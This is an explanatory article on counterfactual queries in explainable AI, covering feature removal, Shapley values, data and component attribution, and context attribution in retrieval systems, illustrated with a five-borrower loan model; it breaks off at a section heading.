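# Counterfactual Queries in Explainable AI: Changing the Features, the Training Data, the Model Type or the Internal Mechanism

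## Four kinds of what-if question about a trained model

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to explain why AI models produce the outputs they do, especially models too large or complex for a person to understand by reading them. For example, someone may want to know why a bank's model refused a loan, or why a classifier labeled a shadow on an X-ray as pneumonia. Many of the field's methods answer a counterfactual query, which is a question about what the model's output would have been if one specified thing had been different.

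A what-if question about a trained model can involve changing a feature of the input (such as an applicant's income), an example in the training data, the type of model the developers trained, or a mechanism inside the finished model. Separate research communities study most of these questions and use different vocabularies, which makes it easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

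### The training pipeline

A training pipeline turns data and design choices into a trained model, and the trained model turns inputs into outputs. Let $D$ stand for the training data. Let $H$ stand for the model type and its settings: whether the developers train a decision tree or a neural network, how many layers the network has, which optimizer (the procedure that adjusts its weights) they use. Let $s$ be the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. If $A$ is the training procedure, $f$ the trained model, $x$ an input and $y$ the output, then

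$$f = A(D, H, s), \qquad y = f(x).$$

A counterfactual query changes one of these things, holds the others fixed and compares two outputs. For changes inside the model, let $m$ be a value that $f$ computes on the way from $x$ to $y$. A prime marks the changed version.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Difference between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| An input feature, in $x$ | $D$, $H$, $s$, and so the whole of $f$ | $f(x') - f(x)$ |
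| The training data, $D$ | $H$, $s$, $x$ | $A(D', H, s)(x) - A(D, H, s)(x)$ |
| The model type or settings, $H$ | $D$, $s$, $x$ | $A(D, H', s)(x) - A(D, H, s)(x)$ |
| A mechanism inside $f$ | $D$, $H$, $s$, $x$ and the rest of $f$ | $f_{m \leftarrow m'}(x) - f(x)$ |

These comparisons take very different amounts of work. Changing $x$ or $m$ only requires running the existing model again. A change to $D$ or $H$ affects the model through $A$, so somebody has to train a second model or estimate what it would have done. A loan applicant who sees only the bank's decision can do neither. Retraining also makes the seed matter. In a neural network, the seed typically sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so two networks with the same data and settings can disagree about a given $x$ just because their seeds differ. This retraining noise can be mistaken for an effect of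 $D$ or $H$.

### One refusal, four answers

Suppose a lender has five past borrowers. Two, with incomes of 20 and 33 (in thousands), defaulted, and the other three, with incomes of 40, 48 and 60, repaid. The lender's model finds the past borrower whose income is nearest to the applicant's. It approves the applicant ($y = 1$) if that borrower repaid and refuses the applicant ($y = 0$) if that borrower defaulted. Training consists of storing the five records. No step is random, so the seed has no effect.

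An applicant earning 35 applies. The record at 33 is 2 away and the record at 40 is 5 away, so the model refuses.

One answer to "why?" is that the applicant's income was too low. The model would have approved an income above 36.5, the midpoint between 33 and 40. Another answer is the record at 33, because without it the nearest borrower would have been the one at 40, who repaid. A third is the type of model. If the three nearest borrowers had voted, the two at 40 and 48 would have outvoted the one at 33. A fourth is the retrieval step inside the model. If that step had returned the record at 40, with the applicant's income and the stored records unchanged, the copying step would have output an approval.

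All four statements are true of the same refusal, and the difference in the table's last column is 1 for each. They are still different facts, as we can see from a second applicant, who earns 32 and is also refused. Deleting the record at 33 would turn this refusal into an approval as well, because the nearest remaining record would be the one at 40 (8 away) rather than the one at 20 (12 away). Letting the three nearest borrowers vote would not, because they are at 33, 40 and 20, and two of them defaulted.

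The answers also depend on what is held fixed. For the applicant earning 35, deleting the record at 40 changes nothing, because the model doesn't use it for this prediction. If the lender had used three voters from the start, deleting it would have made the borrower at 20 the third voter and turned an approval into a refusal. So we can't say how much a record mattered without specifying $H$.

### Causal models and Pearl's three levels

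Structural causal models put this kind of reasoning in a general form. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by four ingredients: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; further variables, whose values the model determines; one function for each of these further variables, which computes its value from other variables and background factors; and a probability distribution over the background variables. The loan model needs only two functions:

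$$r \leftarrow \text{the record in } D \text{ nearest to } x, \qquad y \leftarrow \text{the outcome of } r.$$

The retrieved record determines the decision, not the other way around. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. Forcing the retrieval step to return the record at 40 is an intervention because it sets $r$ to a constant and leaves the function for $y$ unchanged.

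A dice game in the same chapter shows what the replacement does. Someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum, $X$, and their difference, $Y$. The difference is zero with probability 1/6. If the sum is 2, both dice show one and their difference is zero, so $P(Y=0 \mid X=2) = 1$. Now suppose the reporter announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. This is an intervention, written $do(X=2)$. The announcement no longer carries any information about the dice, so $P(Y=0 \mid do(X=2)) = 1/6$.

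The computer scientist Judea Pearl based a hierarchy of causal questions on this difference between seeing a value and setting it. The first level, association, concerns what we can learn about $Y$ by observing $X$. The second, intervention, concerns what would happen to $Y$ if we set $X$. The third, counterfactuals, concerns what $Y$ would have been in a case that has already happened, had $X$ been different. Information from a lower level is not generally enough to answer a question at a higher one. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot work this out from its past sales data, because customers may behave differently at the new price.

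Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which the three levels lead to very different impressions of the same drug. In an imaginary population, a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps them and harms everybody else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have. The association therefore makes the drug look good, with 74% of those who take it surviving, against 32% of those who do not. But if a health official gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, against 40% if nobody took it. The counterfactual question is whether the people who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. About 2% would have. This figure is calculated from the equations, because no experiment can go back and treat the same patients differently.

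Counterfactual questions are easier to answer about a trained model than about a patient. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who has the mechanisms can compute any causal information by simulating them. They consider a full set of mechanisms out of reach in many practical settings, but the owner of $f$ has one. The lender can run the income of 35 through its model again with one thing changed and everything else the same. Although the four answers to the applicant are counterfactuals about a single past decision, each takes only a short calculation.

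The calculation describes only the lender's model, so it does not show whether a higher income would make this applicant more likely to repay. Large language models pose a further difficulty, because someone who has every weight may still not know which internal variables are worth intervening on. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that counterfactual claims about such models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

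### What makes the answer an explanation

Calling the answer to a what-if question an explanation is a further step, and the philosopher James Woodward has made an influential case for it. He holds that explanations answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) lists what is needed to explain why a variable $E$ has its value: a true causal generalization that links $E$ to some variable $C$, the actual value of $C$, and a way to work out from these how $E$ would have differed under other values of $C$. The last requirement excludes irrelevant facts. For example, birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not get pregnant, since he would not have got pregnant without them either.

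Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, apply Woodward's account to black-box predictors. A feature helps explain the output if some intervention on the feature changes the distribution of the output. A strong correlation is not enough, because both may depend on an unmeasured variable. They also doubt that raw inputs are the right variables to ask about, since a single pixel has very little effect on its own. They instead use features a person could name, such as the colour of a bird's wing feathers.

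The relevant causes here are those of the model's output, and they can reverse the causal order of the world. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, not the other way around. But if a program estimates heights from shadows, the length of the shadow explains the program's output.

Woodward's requirements imply that an explanation of an AI model needs a rule as well as a case. The rule has to match the model, within some tolerance, on the actual input and on at least one other input where the model's output differs. "The model approves any income above 36.5" is a rule. "The model would have approved an income of 37" is only a case, which would also be true of a model with a threshold of 35.1 or an erratic model that approves 37 and refuses 45. A case alone may still help when people can guess the rule, as they usually can with incomes and loans, but the guess could easily be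 wrong for a highly non-linear model.

Some rules also explain more than others. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) measures a generalization's depth by the range of interventions under which it holds, and describes turning background conditions into explicit variables as perhaps the most fundamental way to extend that range. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to the time it takes, but only near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws relate the same quantities but include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also work on Mars.

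The lender's rule can gain depth in the same way. "Approve above 36.5" takes the five records as fixed and fails if the record at 33 is removed. A deeper rule places the line halfway between the highest income among borrowers who defaulted and the lowest among those who repaid. This gives 36.5 with all five records and 30 without the record at 33, so one rule covers changes to $x$ and some changes to $D$. It does not cover a change to $H$. With three voters, the line moves to 34, halfway between 20 and 48, because that is where the third voter switches from a borrower who defaulted to one who repaid. A rule that covered everything in the pipeline would be deeper still, but nobody could write it down for a real model.

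People do not usually want a complete explanation anyway. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unstated, and that they select one or two causes from a very large number. To explain why a classifier labelled an image "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to cite the six legs, without mentioning the wings or eyes. But in the loan case, all four answers address the same contrast, refusal rather than approval, so the contrast doesn't determine which one to give. That has to depend on what the applicant or the lender wants to do with the answer.

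### Shared techniques, and a missing category

A large model has too many input features, training examples and internal parts for anyone to test every change one at a time, so researchers have developed shortcuts, mostly within separate fields. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution. Each produces attribution scores, which are numbers for how much each feature, training example or internal component contributed to the output $f(x)$. Zhang, Han and colleagues argue that the shortcuts are largely the same: all three fields use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation, and they differ mainly in what they vary.

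The direct method is perturbation, which means changing something and looking at the output. To test a feature, researchers can cover part of an image with a grey square. To test a training example, they can delete it and retrain the model, which gives its leave-one-out effect. To test a component, they run the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one, then restore one internal activation in the corrupted run to its normal value and measure how much of the original output returns. Single changes miss interactions, so researchers in all three fields also use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a part adds across all possible subsets of the other parts. With $n$ training examples there are $2^n$ subsets, and an exact calculation requires retraining the model on each.

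Using gradients takes much less computation than testing each change separately. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as some quantity changes by a tiny amount, and a few passes through the network yield gradients for many quantities. For features, the gradient itself can serve as the score. For training data, influence functions combine gradients and second derivatives to estimate the effect of leaving out one example, without retraining. For components, attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the difference between an activation's values in two runs.

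The loan model shows what this economy can cost. Its output is flat on both sides of 35, so the gradient with respect to income is exactly zero, even though an extra 2 thousand would reverse the decision. (Neural networks have smoother outputs than this, so the failure will usually be less stark.)

Linear approximation is an intermediate method that switches parts on and off in many combinations, records the outputs, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which parts are present. LIME does this with features, datamodels with training examples, and COAR with model components. Five records have only 32 subsets, so the fit for the applicant earning 35 takes a few minutes by hand. If the empty subset counts as a refusal, the record at 33 gets a weight of about −0.81 and the record at 40 a weight of about +0.19. The record at 40 has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Both numbers are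 correct, because the weight is an average over many possible training sets, most of them missing several records, while the leave-one-out effect applies only to the lender's actual training set.

So two techniques can disagree about the same record, and they are even less likely to agree when their targets differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model whose feature scores show no reliance on sensitive attributes, while component attribution finds neurons that encode biased patterns. They also consider the view that the three fields did well by developing separately and should continue to. They accept that some methods fall outside the three techniques, including sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features in a network's activations. They reply that the scheme covers most representative methods and exposes gaps that researchers could fill. For instance, second-order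 gradient methods exist for features and for data, but their survey lists none for components. The scheme seems right as an account of how people compute the scores, but it gives much less help in deciding which score to compute.

Their scheme also has no place for the model type, $H$, which stays fixed throughout. Datamodels, for example, retrain on each subset of the data "with the given model architecture and training algorithm". One likely reason is that features, training examples and components come as lists whose items can each have a score. The lender's pipeline cannot run with "nearest neighbour" deleted, only with another model type in its place. That replacement gives a comparison between two models, which does not divide credit among items.

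Individual settings within $H$ are easier to study. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) treats hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, as causes of a prediction. One of its questions is how choosing one optimizer over another affects the prediction for a single input $x$, considering only settings that yield models above a given level of performance. Based on preliminary results, the paper also proposes using a second model to estimate the first model's prediction from its hyperparameters alone, which would avoid the need to train the first model.

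## Removing an input feature

Most models need a value for every input feature. A neural network trained on ten features needs ten numbers, and the lender's model needs an applicant's income to compare with its records. In practice, removing a feature therefore means replacing its value with something else, and a removal rule specifies the replacement.

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines feature removal formally. Let $S$ be the set of features to keep and $x_S$ their values. Removing the other features requires a new function, $F(x_S)$, that depends only on the kept features and matches the model $f$ when $S$ contains every feature. Many functions meet these two conditions, and the model doesn't determine which one to use, so two people can correctly remove the same feature from the same model and get different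 answers.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert and colleagues found 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. They describe each method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the effects.

The behaviour being measured is often the prediction for one input. Some methods instead measure the loss (how wrong the prediction is), for one input or averaged over a dataset. This can reverse the sign of a feature's effect. Suppose a lender's model refuses someone who would have repaid. A feature that pushed the model towards refusal contributed to the prediction but made it worse.

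A summary is necessary because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, too many to show. The summary that takes the least computation removes one feature at a time, as Occlusion does when it covers each patch of an image in turn. But if two features carry the same information, removing either one alone may not change the prediction. This problem of redundant causes is not specific to features. Other methods add one feature at a time to an empty input, fit a weighted sum, or search for a small set of features that preserves the prediction on its own. The most popular summary is the Shapley value.

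Any rule for removing features can be combined with any measure of the model's behaviour and any way of summarising the results. Occlusion and RISE, two methods for images, both replace pixels with zeros and measure the prediction, and they differ only in how they summarise the results. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee tried 80 combinations, 68 of which had not been published before.

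### Removal rules

The simplest rule replaces the removed feature with a fixed baseline, such as zero, grey, or the feature's average. It needs only one run of the model per subset, but the baseline may carry information. On images of handwritten digits, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, because replacing black with black changes nothing. Yet Covert and colleagues point out that the empty space at the top of a 4 helps distinguish it from a 9.

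A second rule draws the removed values from the overall distribution. To remove an applicant's income, one borrows the incomes of many randomly chosen people, runs the model on each, and averages the outputs. The draws ignore the features that stay. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) adds a detail: this breaks the dependence between kept and removed features but preserves the dependence among the removed ones, since their values come from the same person. These are independent draws in what follows. (The literature calls them marginal or, confusingly, interventional.)

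Conditional draws come only from people who share the kept values. If the applicant is a surgeon and the model keeps that fact, the replacement incomes are surgeons' incomes. With $\bar S$ for the removed features, $r$ for a fixed baseline and $f_S$ for a model trained only on the features in $S$, the four main rules are:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}) \qquad \text{(fixed baseline)}$$
$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \qquad \text{(independent draws)}$$
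$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \qquad \text{(conditional draws)}$$
$$F(x_S) = f_S(x_S) \qquad \text{(retraining without the feature)}$$

Sampling the removed feature conditional on the kept ones is hard because, once the kept features include a few continuous measurements, no other person in the data will match them exactly. Researchers therefore train either a generative model to fill in plausible values or a surrogate model to predict $f$'s output from partial inputs.

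Retraining avoids made-up inputs but requires training a new model for every subset of features. The other three rules leave $f$ alone and change $x$, whereas retraining changes the data and produces a different model. The result therefore shows what the developers would have got if they had never collected the feature, which may have little to do with how $f$ uses it.

Covert and colleagues tested how much the choice of rule matters in practice on census data with 12 features, few enough to train a separate model on every subset. They treated these separate models as the best available approximation to conditional draws. The surrogate model's explanations were the closest to theirs on average, with occasional large errors. Fixed baselines gave very different explanations. Drawing the removed features jointly or one by one made almost no difference, which suggests that the features did not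 depend on each other strongly, or that the model ignored the dependence.

Some methods only partly remove a feature. Blurring an image leaves large objects such as mountains recognisable. In tabular data, LIME replaces a category with any category except the original, so the replacement still depends on the value being removed.

### Shapley values, and two features that are always equal

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies it to predictions. Let $u(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ remain. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

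$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \big),$$

where $D$ is the set of all $d$ features. In words: restore the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average this over every possible order of arrival. The scores always add up to the difference between the full output and the output with everything removed.

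*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A model has two binary features that are always equal, and each takes the value 1 half the time. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The input to explain is $(1, 1)$.

Under both rules, the average output is 0.5 when no features are kept, and the output is 1 when feature 1 is kept. When only feature 2 is kept, drawing $x_1$ independently makes it 1 half the time, so the output averages 0.5. Drawing $x_1$ conditional on $x_2 = 1$ always gives $x_1 = 1$, so the output is 1.

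Under independent draws, feature 1 adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and feature 2 adds nothing, so their scores are 0.5 and 0. Under conditional draws, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging the two orders gives each feature a score of 0.25.

| Removal rule | $u(\varnothing)$ | $u(\{1\})$ | $u(\{2\})$ | $u(\{1,2\})$ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
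| Fixed baseline of (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Independent draws | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Conditional draws | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Retraining | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

(The retraining row assumes that the outcome to predict always equals the two features. A model trained on feature 2 alone would then predict it perfectly.)

### True to the model or true to the data

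Janzing and colleagues consider the score of 0.25 for feature 2 a mistake, since the model never uses that feature. Their causal argument separates a person's true features from the numbers typed into the algorithm. The true features may be related, but the typed numbers can be set one by one, and only they cause the output. Observing that $x_2$ is 1 may tell us something about $x_1$, but setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves the input for $x_1$ unchanged, so the removed features should be averaged over their overall distribution.

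The original SHAP paper defined removing a feature by conditional draws, but approximated these with independent draws because they were easier to compute. Other researchers then developed better approximations to the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent draws were correct from the start, and that the later work made SHAP worse.

Covert and colleagues defend conditional draws by interpreting $F(x_S)$ differently, as the model's estimate of the outcome for someone who knows only the kept features. They prove that conditional draws are the only rule that makes these estimates consistent with the laws of probability and the distribution of the data. In the example, anyone who knows $x_2 = 1$ also knows $x_1 = 1$, so an estimate of 0.5 does not use all the available information. On this view, independent draws are an approximation that assumes the features are unrelated,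 and replacing a feature with its average also assumes the model is linear.

A practical objection to independent draws is that they feed the model impossible inputs. Half of the draws with $x_1$ fixed at 1 produce the input $(1, 0)$, which never occurs. This is harmless when $f = x_1$. But suppose a model $g$ matches $f$ on every input except $(1, 0)$, where it returns 5. The two models give the same output in every real case, yet independent draws now give scores of 1.5 and −1 for the input $(1, 1)$, while conditional draws still give 0.25 and 0.25. The scores from independent draws are of little use to a developer whose model will only ever receive real cases.

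Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that both rules are legitimate and the choice depends on the application. They recommend independent draws for finding out how a particular model behaves and conditional draws for using the model to learn about the world.

They support each half with an experiment. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell far more with the ranking from independent draws. This was more or less guaranteed, so the experiment illustrates the point about loans but doesn't test it. For a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the score from independent draws is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how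 much the output falls when feature $i$ moves to its average.

In the other, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional draws recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit across the group. The model type also matters, because an elastic net shares weight among correlated genes, so even independent draws spread the credit.

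Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional draws gave some of the credit for the model's predictions to body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with the inputs. Including body mass index in the explanation also lowered the other features' scores. These scores could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses proxies for a protected characteristic, although a table of correlations might work as well. They would mislead a person who wants to know which value to change to get a different prediction.

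The reply seems right to judge both rules by their use, but "true to the data" overstates what conditional draws show, because they reflect correlations rather than causes. *Causal Shapley Values* also accounts for the causal relationships between features.

 

The method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) requires a causal graph, which shows which features affect which others. If more education raises income, setting a person's education also changes the incomes that the method samples for them, but it would not if the two were merely correlated. Few people who deploy a model have a causal graph of its features.

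The results of conditional draws also depend on which model the developers happened to train. Suppose the two features in the example agree only 90% of the time, and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ predict the outcome equally well. For the input $(1, 1)$, conditional draws give 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$ if the model is $f = x_1$, and the reverse if it is $f = x_2$. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified, assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different features. In the example, a ranking that is faithful to each model must put $x_1$ first for one and $x_2$ first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same for both has to leave the features tied.

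### LIME and Integrated Gradients

LIME's scores are the coefficients of the linear model it fits, so their meaning depends on how much weight the fit gives each altered copy of the input. Covert and colleagues show that one choice of weights yields Shapley values. Equal weights yield Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect equally over all subsets of the other features. Giving weight only to nearly complete inputs yields the effects of removing one feature at a time.

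Integrated Gradients does not switch features on and off. It moves from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ in a straight line and adds up the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

These methods estimate different quantities, so their results would differ even if computed exactly. An example is $f = x_1 x_2^2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$.

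| Quantity | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when only this feature goes to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, or LIME with equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Gradient at the input | 1 | 2 |

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients measure different quantities, so a difference between their results doesn't mean that either is inaccurate. The Shapley value gives the two features equal credit because the output is zero unless both are present. Integrated Gradients also uses intermediate feature values, where the squared feature has twice the effect.

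The disagreement comes from the curvature of $f$. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that a broad family of scores, including Integrated Gradients, equals the gradient times the input plus a remainder that is zero when the model is linear. For complex models the differences can be large. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every such method makes assumptions, and ask researchers to report the baseline, removal rule and other choices along with the scores.

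### What the scores reveal about nearby inputs

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a positive score for a feature such as income does not, in general, imply that a higher income would raise the output, nor does a score of zero imply that income makes no difference. People often make both inferences. The paper mentions a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to show that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's results.

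The theorems apply to scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline distribution. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP with independent draws and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional draws break linearity when features are dependent. For $f = x_1$, the function for $x_2$ is zero, so $x_2$ should score 0, but conditional draws give it 0.25.

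The lender's model shows why completeness causes trouble. It has one feature, so the score for income must equal the whole difference between the applicant's output and the average. The applicant earning 35 gets an output of 0. If the baseline is the five past borrowers, whose average output is 0.6, the score is −0.6. Now replace the model with one that approves any income above 39. The five borrowers get the same outputs as before and the score is still −0.6, but the applicant needs another 4 thousand instead of 1.5. A stranger model could approve 34, refuse 36, and agree with the original on all five borrowers. Its score would be −0.6 too, although this applicant would do better by earning less. (With only one feature, independent and conditional draws coincide, so conditional draws offer no way out here.)

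Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this under two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline distribution gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

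Then, for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a model whose output rises with the feature from one whose output falls. In statistical terms, any test based on the score satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If a test guarantees a 0.8 probability of detecting a falling output, it can guarantee at most a 0.2 probability of recognising a rising one, which is no better than guessing "falling" at random 80% of the time.

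This is a worst-case result, and real models might behave better than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies, the first of which uses very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

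The second is an experiment with ten neural networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. One feature at a time was varied by up to 10% of its range, to check whether the scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was hard because each pixel counted as a separate feature, and a single pixel rarely affects the output much.

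Several things escape the theorems. If the model is linear, the scores do reveal its behaviour. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient works, since it ignores the baseline and depends only on the model near the input. And anyone who can run the model can change the feature and look. Suppose that the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, and we want to detect whether it moves by more than $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$. Testing $n$ random points never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability of at least

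$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs are enough to exceed 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten features, which is still feasible for many models. For a question about one feature and one range of values, there seems to be little reason to compute a Shapley value instead. Finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision is a different problem, because it involves searching over many features at once.

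### Checking explanations by removing features again

A common way to test an explanation is to remove the features it ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops. But this test also needs a removal rule, and it favours explanations that use the same rule.

Covert and colleagues demonstrated this on 100 images of digits. They removed pixels in order of importance and measured the model's average loss. A higher loss means the explanation found pixels that mattered. Both explanations below use Shapley values.

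| Removal rule in the test | Explanation with zeros | Explanation with a surrogate model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace pixels with zeros | 10.29 | 4.44 |
| Use the surrogate model | 0.47 | 3.15 |
| Use a new model trained with missing pixels | 0.69 | 3.73 |

Which method looks better depends on the rule. If researchers had reported only the first row, zeros would have seemed the better way to explain this model.

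Training a new model, as in the last row, deals with the problem of unnatural inputs. A network that has never seen a digit with half its pixels blacked out may fail because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels were informative. Training on such images teaches the network how to interpret the blanks. ROAR, a test that Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same reasoning by removing the top-ranked features, training a new model on what is left, and measuring the loss of accuracy.

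However, the new model can learn to use the remaining features. In the example of the two equal features, a model retrained without $x_1$ would use $x_2$ and lose no accuracy. The test would rate $x_1$ as unimportant, even though it is the only feature that $f$ uses. Tests that involve retraining therefore measure how much information a feature adds to the others, and an explanation's high score on them is weak evidence that it describes the original model.

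### Removing parts of a prompt

Language models accept text of any length, so one can delete a word, a sentence or a document from the input without a rule for what replaces it. But the remaining text may be something nobody would write, and the model may already have learned the deleted information in training.

Deleting single words from an input can show which words mattered to one language model, but the result is poor evidence about another model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measures how well the effects of deletions on one language model match the effects on another. The median agreement is 0.451 when sentences are deleted and 0.168 when single words are deleted. The drop is about as large between open models that run deterministically, so random variation in the outputs of hosted models doesn't explain it.

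When a system retrieves documents and places them in the prompt, users want to know which passage an answer came from. Leave-one-out methods delete each passage in turn and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. ContextCite deletes random combinations of passages and fits a weighted sum, much as LIME does.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) examined passages that repeat something the model learned in training. Deleting such a passage changes the model's output little, so it can score near zero, like an irrelevant passage, even when it fully supports the answer. They fine-tuned models on one set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with three passages from that set and three from documents the models had not seen. Four attribution methods could not reliably tell the two kinds of passage apart, and they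 ranked passages differently before and after fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful because the passage supports the answer equally well in both cases. This criticism seems too harsh. A model that has learned a fact depends less on a passage that states it, so the passage's leave-one-out score should fall. The score measures this dependence, and it is a mistake to read it as a measure of how well the passage supports the answer.

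In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replace a fact instead of deleting it. For example, if the passages and the model's answer give the same date, they change the date throughout the passages and ask again. The model relied on the passages if it now gives the false date, and on memory if it repeats the original. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. Among the four larger models, at least 89% of these claims still had a citation.

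They then checked whether deletion could identify the same claims, using AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667, depending on the model, and deleting all the passages scored between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite scored 0.507. The scores are well below 1 because a model may know a date and still defer to the passage. Deleting the passage then leaves the answer unchanged, which suggests the model relied on memory, while falsifying the passage changes the answer, which suggests it relied on the passage. Both results are correct because deletion and falsification answer different counterfactual queries.

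Substitution also has a baseline problem, since the result depends on the replacement value. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. An early version of the experiment also left the original dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, produced an answer containing the false date, the date it had learned, and an objection that the source appeared to be wrong.

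## Finding the input change that would alter a decision

To find a counterfactual explanation, someone chooses the output they want, and an algorithm searches for a changed input, usually close to the original, on which the model produces it. This reverses the order of feature-removal tests, in which someone changes the input first and then observes the output. For the applicant earning 35, the desired output is an approval, and the nearest input that produces one is an income just above 36.5.

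The search is trivial with one feature, but with a dozen, many different changes might turn a refusal into an approval, so the method must also define which change is best.

### The search as an optimisation problem

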